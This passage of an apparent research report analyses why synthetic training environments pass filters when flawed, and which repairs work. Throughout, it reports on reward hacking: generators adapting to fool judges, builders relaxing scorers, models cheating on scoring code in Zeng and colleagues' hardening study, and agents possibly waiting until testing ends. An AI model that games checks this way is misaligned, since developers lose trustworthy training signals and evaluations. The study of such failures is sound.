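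No published audit seems to have classified a learned simulator's errors the way RIVER classified terminal tasks, but Sun and colleagues measured the effect of simulated program output separately from the effect of the verdicts. Under real tests, an existing agent solved 68.4% of problems when it received real command output and 60.2% when their best simulator supplied the output. The agent had not trained against the simulator, so adaptation to the simulator can't explain the drop.

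### The answer by pipeline type

| Pipeline | Probable main source of bad environments | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass filtering | Criterion gaps, plus ordinary errors where few candidates are good | Fairly strong for software tasks, thin elsewhere |
| Retry loop | The same | Moderate, because few audits separate first drafts from revisions |
| Generator fine-tuned on accepted outputs | Criterion gaps that retraining widens | Weak |
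| Generator rewarded by the filter | Adaptation if the filter was strict at first, otherwise errors it already made | Moderate, but almost none of it concerns whole environments |

In one-pass filtering, the generator never receives a verdict, so it can adapt only to criteria it was given or could infer. The incomplete unit tests and *Arctic-SWE* are both consistent with this.

The best evidence against it is that a filter's error rate can change greatly with the generator. In *Variation in Verification*, one judge's false-accept rate was 32% with a weak model and 83% with a stronger one. If 60% of items are good and the judge accepts 90% of those, that change alone would double the share of accepted items that are bad, from 19% to 38%, though a stronger generator's higher proportion of good items can offset this. An audit of a single batch can't detect the effect because it has no earlier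 false-accept rate to compare with. Unfamiliar material could therefore be causing more bad environments than the audits suggest.

Retry loops raise the bad share even if the generator learns nothing, because they fill the set with hard themes. It is harder to tell how much the generator's response to feedback adds, but two pipelines give a rough limit. On one set of pull requests, SWE-Universe's loop raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%. About 12% of the successful builds therefore depended on the loop, so even if all of those were bad, the response to rejections could account for a bad share of at most about 12%. This limit excludes any adaptation before submission, when the builder could test its own scripts. In POSEIDON, which also gives its generator feedback, the audited bad share from all causes was at most 4.5%.

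*ProbeAgent* raises the strongest objection. If a reference solution fails because the scorer is too strict, the builder can correct the solution or relax the scorer. The execution check accepts either change, and relaxing the scorer is often easier. Some of the 565 shortcuts may be a response to rejection, even though they look like a criterion gap. The published totals combine first drafts with revisions, so they can't show whether shortcuts became more common after feedback.

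*The Verifier is the Curriculum* describes an experiment in which a video-game generator was fine-tuned on the games its filter accepted. The filter tested only whether a game launched, and the share of launching games that did not follow the design brief rose from about 43% to 66% over three rounds. About two thirds of the final bad share was present from the start, and retraining added the rest. By this rough division, the original gap between launching and following the brief would be the larger source of bad games, even in a loop that trains on its own output. SWE-Universe can't confirm the pattern, because nobody knows how many shortcuts its detector missed.

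*Debate as Reward* shows that when the filter rewards the generator, the generator's adaptation can account for nearly all of the bad outputs. The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, where wrong answers made up 72% of what the judge accepted before training and 79% after.

Zhou found a similar result without any training. On programming problems, a small model that could reason normally solved 30% and accepted 44.5% of its wrong programs when judging its own work. By the formula for the bad share, about 54% of the programs it accepted were wrong. When Llama-3.1-8B both wrote and judged the mathematics answers, it accepted only 13% of its wrong answers at first, and training inflated its approval less than Qwen's.

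These cases differ partly because adaptation can do more damage when the filter starts out strict. Suppose that 20% of candidates are good throughout, that the filter accepts 96% of those, and that the generator eventually learns to get every bad candidate accepted.

| False-accept rate before training | Bad share before | Bad share after | Added by adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 81% | 73 points |
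| 20% | 45% | 81% | 35 points |
| 65% | 73% | 81% | 8 points |

The final bad share is the same in every row because the base rate limits how high it can go. If 80% of candidates are good, even a filter that accepted every bad candidate would leave a bad share of 21%.

A strict filter can also give the generator fewer successes to learn from, which may explain why inflation was smaller with Llama and why the strict judge in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* was not exploited by any model. PROPEL's generator even wrote more useful tasks after training on a weak classifier's scores. So developers have reason to suspect adaptation when a generator is trained on the filter's reward, but they need the false-accept rate from before training to know how many of the bad environments adaptation explains.

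## Which repairs work against which mechanism?

The odds that an accepted candidate is bad are (1 − *p*)/*p* × *f*/*t*, so developers can improve a training set by changing the filter to lower *f*/*t* or by getting the generator to write fewer bad candidates, which raises *p*. The better choice depends on why bad candidates are getting through, because a repair that works against one cause may have no effect on another, or make it worse.

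### A second vote

The obvious repair for a noisy judge is to ask it twice and keep only the candidates that pass both times. If a bad candidate has a 10% chance of passing each time and the two verdicts are independent, it has a 1% chance of passing both. If the judge's error is fixed to the item, the second verdict repeats the first and the false-accept rate stays at 10%. For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between the two verdicts on bad candidates. Then

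false-accept rate with two votes = *f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*)

The same formula with *t* in place of *f* gives the true-accept rate. The table uses *f* = 10% and *t* = 90%, and assumes the same correlation for good and bad candidates.

| Correlation between votes | *f* with two votes | *t* with two votes | Bad share at *p* = 60% | Bad share at *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 81% | 0.8% | 10% |
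| 0.1 | 1.9% | 82% | 1.5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 86% | 4.1% | 37% |
| 1 (fixed to the item) | 10% | 90% | 6.9% | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between votes nearly doubles the false-accept rate compared with independent votes. In the Agent World Model study, GPT-5.1 rarely changed its verdict, so asking it twice would probably give results closer to the bottom row than the top row.

The same arithmetic applies to the labels a classifier learns from. If three annotators each mislabel 10% of tasks independently, the majority label is wrong on 2.8% of tasks. If their errors all come from misreading the same instruction in the same way, the majority label is still wrong on 10%.

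### Votes from different judges

Errors from different judges should be more independent than errors from one judge asked repeatedly. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured how much mixing judges helps, using published verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge, and the majority verdict decided the outcome.

On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%. With 64 candidates per question, the extra calls added 4.8 percentage points to the share of questions answered correctly. On MATH-500, they changed that share by at most 0.3 points.

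The difference comes from how many judges accept each wrong answer. A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote amplifies whatever verdict most judges give. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the precision of the accepted set exactly when they multiply false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. Precision fell on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, though average precision barely changed.

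The voting rule also affects precision. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of answers are correct, and judges always accept nine tenths of these and always reject the rest. Of the wrong answers, 60% pass a judge call three times out of four, and the others pass one time in twenty. A single call gives 56% precision, and a majority vote over very many calls gives 50%. Requiring answers to pass both of two calls would give 64%, because even the convincing wrong answers often fail one of them. Unanimity therefore seems the better default for training sets, where losing some good candidates usually does little harm. It can't remove a wrong answer that every judge accepts, which is why the ensemble in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* still let through more than half of the wrong answers after training.

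Developers can use a small labelled sample to check whether extra votes are worth adding, but they should analyse easy and hard tasks separately. Iyengar's model, which used each judge's average error rates, overestimated the gain on GPQA (10.0 points predicted, 4.8 actual) because the judges' accuracy depended on question difficulty.

### A higher pass mark

Raising the pass mark removes ordinary noise but also rejects good candidates, so whether it helps depends on how many candidates there are. In Iyengar's example from software repair, a language model scored an agent's bug fixes. With one attempt per bug, rejecting every fix that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a correct fix the filter had rejected. The best policy was no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two and a stricter one from four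 onwards.

The same choice arises in a pipeline meant to produce one environment per theme, and hard themes have the fewest good candidates to lose. A higher pass mark also backfires if the filter makes a few very large errors, as in the earlier example where the strictest setting gave the worst results.

### Refitting after a change of generator

Drift sometimes requires a new pass mark rather than a new filter. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the stronger model. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about what chance would produce. So the reward models were giving the stronger model's answers higher scores, whether the answers were right or wrong.

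This repair needs only some labelled answers from the new generator, but it doesn't remove the false accepts that existed before the change. It also doesn't work for tests that return only pass or fail, because they have no threshold to adjust. The original tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are of this kind. They accepted 1.5% of wrong solutions from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o, and the only remedy is to write more tests.

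If the filter also ranks the new candidates badly, it needs retraining on fresh labels. The candidates to label should be sampled from the generator's unfiltered output, because labels on accepted candidates alone can't show what the filter wrongly rejects.

Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, go further and recompute the filter's scores throughout training. At each step, their method checks whether a synthetic example would push the model's parameters in the same direction as recent real examples do. The method dropped between a fifth and a third of the synthetic data. Accuracy at classifying photographs was 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points higher than with all the synthetic images, depending on which model had generated them. Dropping the same proportion at random changed accuracy by −0.1 to +0.3 points.

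Wu and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring batches produced an early peak in accuracy but a lower average over the run than batches with moderate scores. Their method therefore treats unusually high scores as suspect too. It relies on real training data that represents the goal. In an environment pipeline, the nearest equivalent would be a set of hand-checked environments.

### Marking down unfamiliar candidates

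Until new labels arrive, a filter can abstain on cases outside its support. In the earlier example with short, medium and long tasks, sending every long task to a human reviewer would cut the share of bad candidates that the filter accepts by itself from 32.5% to 10%. The developers would have to pay for the reviews or go without long tasks.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of unfamiliar answers instead of rejecting them. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict how a reward model represents each one internally. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. They tested this by having Llama-3.2-3B write 512 answers to each question and submitting the top-ranked one. The table gives the share of submitted answers that were correct.

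| Ranking | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty for unfamiliarity | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Familiarity only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% accuracy with fewer candidates before falling to 71.5%, and the penalty prevented most of that fall. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, so much of the benefit came from avoiding unusual answers, regardless of how the reward model scored them.

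This may not carry over to environments. Correct solutions to a school problem tend to look alike, but the most useful new environment may be unlike anything in the training data, and the penalty would count against it. The penalty also doesn't help against a defect that is common in familiar tasks.

### Quantilization

Another way to limit extreme selection is to stop taking the top candidate. Jessica Taylor proposed this in a paper on *quantilizers*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that trades on the stock market to make money, without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the top 10%.

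Sampling at random from the top fraction *q* of candidates makes no candidate more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before selection. If one candidate in a thousand has a disastrous flaw that earns it a very high score, sampling from the top 10% picks such a candidate at most 1% of the time. Taking the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would pick one about 63% of the time. *Embedded Agency* compares sampling from the top fraction to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it.

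The guarantee weakens as the flaw becomes more common or *q* gets smaller. In the earlier example where one candidate in a hundred received 60 undeserved points, flawed candidates would make up a tenth of the top 10% but nearly nine tenths of the top 1%. If 90% of candidates are bad, the bound guarantees nothing. Quantilization therefore protects against rare and serious errors but not against a low base rate of good candidates. It also needs a trustworthy starting distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from. A generator already trained on the filter's verdicts is a poor choice for this.

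Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee when there is a limit to how far the proxy can underrate an action. Without that limit, imitating the starting distribution gives a better guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games, using human demonstrations as the starting distribution. On all three, the quantilizers beat agents that maximised the proxy, but they clearly beat plain imitation on only one, with *q* = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

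### Why a distance penalty can fail

When developers train a generator by reinforcement learning, they usually penalize its KL divergence from the original model, as PROPEL did. They hope that keeping the generator close to familiar output will keep it where the filter is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the filter's errors are heavy-tailed. A generator can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

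Suppose that one output in *t*² scores above *t*, so that one in a million scores above 1,000, and that all scores above 1,000 are errors. If the generator learns to write such outputs 1% of the time, its average score rises by about 20. Its KL divergence from the original generator is only about 0.08, less than half the divergence produced by picking the better of two candidates. The other 99% of its output is unchanged, so the quality is no better. If the chance of a score above *t* fell exponentially instead, as e^(−*t*), writing outputs that score above 1,000 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 10, and a moderate KL penalty would prevent it.

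The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Gradually loosening it then lets quality rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. The exploit would gain little against one of the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined. If 1% of a generator's outputs were the highest-scoring input they found, its KL divergence would be about 13 and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

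Yu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that limits on the whole distribution are too strict, because they restrict every unusual answer equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. A penalty can therefore fail to prevent a few huge errors while also suppressing good but novel candidates.

### Keeping information from the generator

Withholding the judge's verdicts from the generator stops it from adapting to them, but also prevents useful repairs of the kind that POSEIDON's feedback allows. Developers could compromise by returning the error messages from running the code while keeping the judge's reasons private, since error messages mostly describe real faults and the judge's reasons also reveal how it evaluates code. Acceptance criteria in the prompt would still give the generator information about the judge, as would using the same model for both.

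Refitting the filter helps less here than it does against drift. Suppose each refit brings the false-accept rate back to 10%, and the generator pushes it up steadily to 50% before the next one. At a base rate of 60% and a true-accept rate of 90%, the average bad share is 18%, compared with 27% if the developers never refit. This improvement lasts only as long as they keep paying for labels. Refitting can also reduce usefulness, as with PROPEL's extra probe, which restored the variety of tasks but kept only half of the gain.

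A hidden check reveals adaptation but does not prevent it, and it works only as long as nobody uses its results for selection. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a generator, all with a true bad share of 10%, audits 200 accepted environments from each and keeps the version with the best result. By chance alone, the winner's measured bad share will be about 6%. The team needs to audit a new sample from the winner to get an unbiased estimate.

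Small trials may also make a repair look safer than it is. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversarial effects are the hardest to observe when optimisation is weak. An agent with its own aims may wait until testing is over, and exploits that arise from the system's own optimisation appear only once that optimisation is strong enough. Developers should therefore test a repair with as much training as they plan to use.

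### Searching for weaknesses and repairing them

Developers can also look for the exploits before a trained model finds them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, did this for the code that scores an agent's work. The party that adapts here is the agent that trains on the environments, not the generator that writes them.

They began by auditing 1,860 command-line tasks from five collections. Three strong models that could not see the scoring code tried to pass each task without doing the work. A judge model classified 3,632 of their 4,848 passing attempts as cheating. These attempts came from 409 tasks, or 22% of those audited. The researchers checked the first 49 of those 409 tasks by hand and found no mistakes by the judge. The true share of exploitable tasks is probably higher, because the models may have missed some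 weaknesses.

The repair process then works as follows.

1. The system runs the reference solution, notes which files it produces, and from then on copies only those files into a separate container for scoring. The agent can no longer tamper with the scorer directly.
2. An attacking model reads the scoring code and gets three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, a fixing model changes the scoring code, the agent's workspace or the list of files to copy.
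4. The system accepts the change only if a reviewer finds that the task still means the same thing, all known honest solutions still pass, and a new solver can complete the task without hints.
5. The next attack targets the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, to attack and repair 102 tasks from Terminal Bench. They then tested the results against three stronger models. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded before and after hardening.

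| Model | Cheating, scoring code hidden | Cheating, scoring code visible | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

A weaker model can make tasks much harder for stronger ones to exploit, with little effect on honest work. Much of the protection still depends on hiding the scoring code, since all three models cheated far more often when they could read it. The results were also weaker on 155 automatically generated tasks from the SETA collection, the closest match to the environments discussed here. On these tasks, with the scoring code hidden, Claude Opus 5's success at cheating fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and its honest success from 95.3% to 90.3%.

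Repeating the search made a large difference, as the results for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal Bench show.

| Method | Cheating, code hidden | Cheating, code visible | Honest attempts | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate container only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% | – |
| One repair after up to 15 attacks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% | $0.24 |
| Up to 15 rounds of attack and repair | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% | $1.45 |
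| The same without the checks in step 4 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% | $2.08 |

A single repair blocks the attacks already found but not those that remain possible after it is made. In one task, attacks first tampered with the tests, then interfered with how the scorer compared results, and each needed its own repair.

Without the checks in step 4, the scorer looks more secure, but it rejects an additional fifth of all honest attempts. An agent in training would get no reward for that correct work. Replaying known solutions isn't enough to prevent this. One repair passed a replay of all 11, but a new solver then failed because its honest solution needed a file the repair had excluded.

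After 15 rounds, Claude Opus 5 could still cheat on 17.6% of the Terminal Bench tasks in at least one of three attempts with the code hidden. Reinforcement learning involves many more attempts and reinforces the ones that succeed. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained an agent on the hardened tasks.

Developers could run the same loop on a filter. An attacker would write bad environments, and after each repair the filter would still have to accept a set of known good ones. This would catch exploitable errors and some criterion gaps, provided that the judge of the attacks can tell good environments from bad ones.

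### Building validity in

The repairs so far are meant to catch bad candidates, but producing fewer of them can be more effective. Raising the base rate of good candidates from 10% to 60% multiplies the odds that an accepted candidate is good by 13.5, as much as cutting the false-accept rate from 10% to 0.7%. It also helps with defects that the filter doesn't test for, which voting or refitting on the same criteria can't fix. RIVER's training gains suggest that auditing data and discarding what fails also works, but this may leave very little, since RIVER's auditor passed only 3.3% of one collection.

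The most thorough approach is to generate environments by fixed rules. In *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026), programs build fictional worlds by generating people, connecting them as relatives and friends, and writing an article about each from templates. An agent has to search the articles to answer questions such as "Who is the sister of a friend of Alice's parent?" The program that writes each question also writes a logical query that computes the answer. Generating the questions and answers uses no language model, so neither can contain a model's mistake.

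After training on about 55,000 such questions, all four small models tested did better on questions about the real world. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average score on three established benchmarks rose from 30.8 to 52.2 out of 100. Training on the same number of real questions gave 56.7, because those questions come from the same edition of Wikipedia as the benchmarks. On benchmarks built from newer editions, training on the fictional worlds gave this model better results.

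The rules also narrow coverage, because they produce only one kind of task, in template language, about one kind of relationship. Even valid questions can teach agents the wrong thing. When Kabra and colleagues added conditions such as a person's hobby, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box, because a rare hobby led straight to the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps, and their performance on real questions suffered.

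*Solution-first* design allows more variety. In *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a language model first writes a blueprint with the solution, the data it requires and the criteria for success. The system then builds the environment and runs the solution on the finished data to compute the correct answer. The task and the environment together must contain everything an agent needs.

This reduces defects but doesn't eliminate them. After three rounds of repair, 85% and 80% of the tasks in two sets of 350 candidates were usable. In the set with the lower yield, defects had made some tasks look difficult. Before repair, 57% of its tasks (about 200) were hard for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that its average score was below 0.30. After repair, 39% of the usable tasks (109) were hard, and the number of easy tasks had risen from 105 to 143. A pipeline that rewards difficulty without removing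 defects would therefore favour broken tasks.

AutoGym works best when someone can write down the solution in advance. Noronha and colleagues say that open-ended tasks still rely partly on a language model's judgement. A model that rated the environments gave its lowest mark, 78 out of 100, to the realism of the tools, which were simplified copies of real ones.

A third approach copies real websites. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), a coding agent gets screenshots of a site and builds a working version with its own database. Each task comes with a short program that looks up the answer in the database. If the program fails, the task is impossible; otherwise, its output becomes the answer key. A site takes about 83 minutes and $3.60 to build.

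Executable checks can be wrong. Four graduate students reviewed a small sample and found that 90% of the tasks were possible but only 76% of the automatic judges were correct. Most of the errors occurred because resetting the database filled it with different random data, so the stored answers no longer applied. Chae and colleagues could fix these errors by rerunning the programs, but until then the affected checks are consistently wrong, and repeating them against the same stored answers won't help.

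Coverage suffers here too. The coding agent failed to build 39 of 136 sites, mostly because of incomplete setup or conflicts between sites on one server. Sites that serve video or documents are harder to copy faithfully, and the copies leave out payments and personal data. An agent trained on these copies would get little practice with the tasks where mistakes harm users most.

### When the repair doesn't fit the cause

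A repair that doesn't match the mechanism does the most harm when it improves a measured number while the share of bad outputs stays the same or rises, because developers then have no reason to keep looking.

| Repair | Cause it doesn't address | What happens | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the same judge again | Errors fixed to the item | *f* stays at 10% | Double the judging bill, and unearned confidence |
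| Ensemble of judges | A blind spot that the judges share | All of them accept the same plausible candidates, and training against them produces more | Several times the judging bill, while the judges' agreement hides the problem |
| Higher pass mark | A few very large errors, or unfamiliar candidates at the top of the ranking | The errors fill the accepted set | Fewer environments and possibly a larger bad share |
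| Refitting on fresh labels | A generator that keeps adapting | Another flaw takes over | New labels every round, with the bad share rising in between |
| Distance limit or abstention | A criterion gap in familiar tasks | The defect passes as often as before | Loss of new kinds of task |
| Withholding verdicts | Ordinary filter errors or a criterion gap | The bad share hardly changes | Loss of candidates that feedback would have repaired |
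| Hardening without checks on honest work | Scoring that is already too strict | The scorer rejects more correct solutions | Honest success falls, from 91% to 71% in Zeng and colleagues' test |
| Generating by fixed rules | Random errors by a judge whose candidates are mostly good | The errors disappear, but a second vote might have caught them | Loss of realistic and open-ended tasks |
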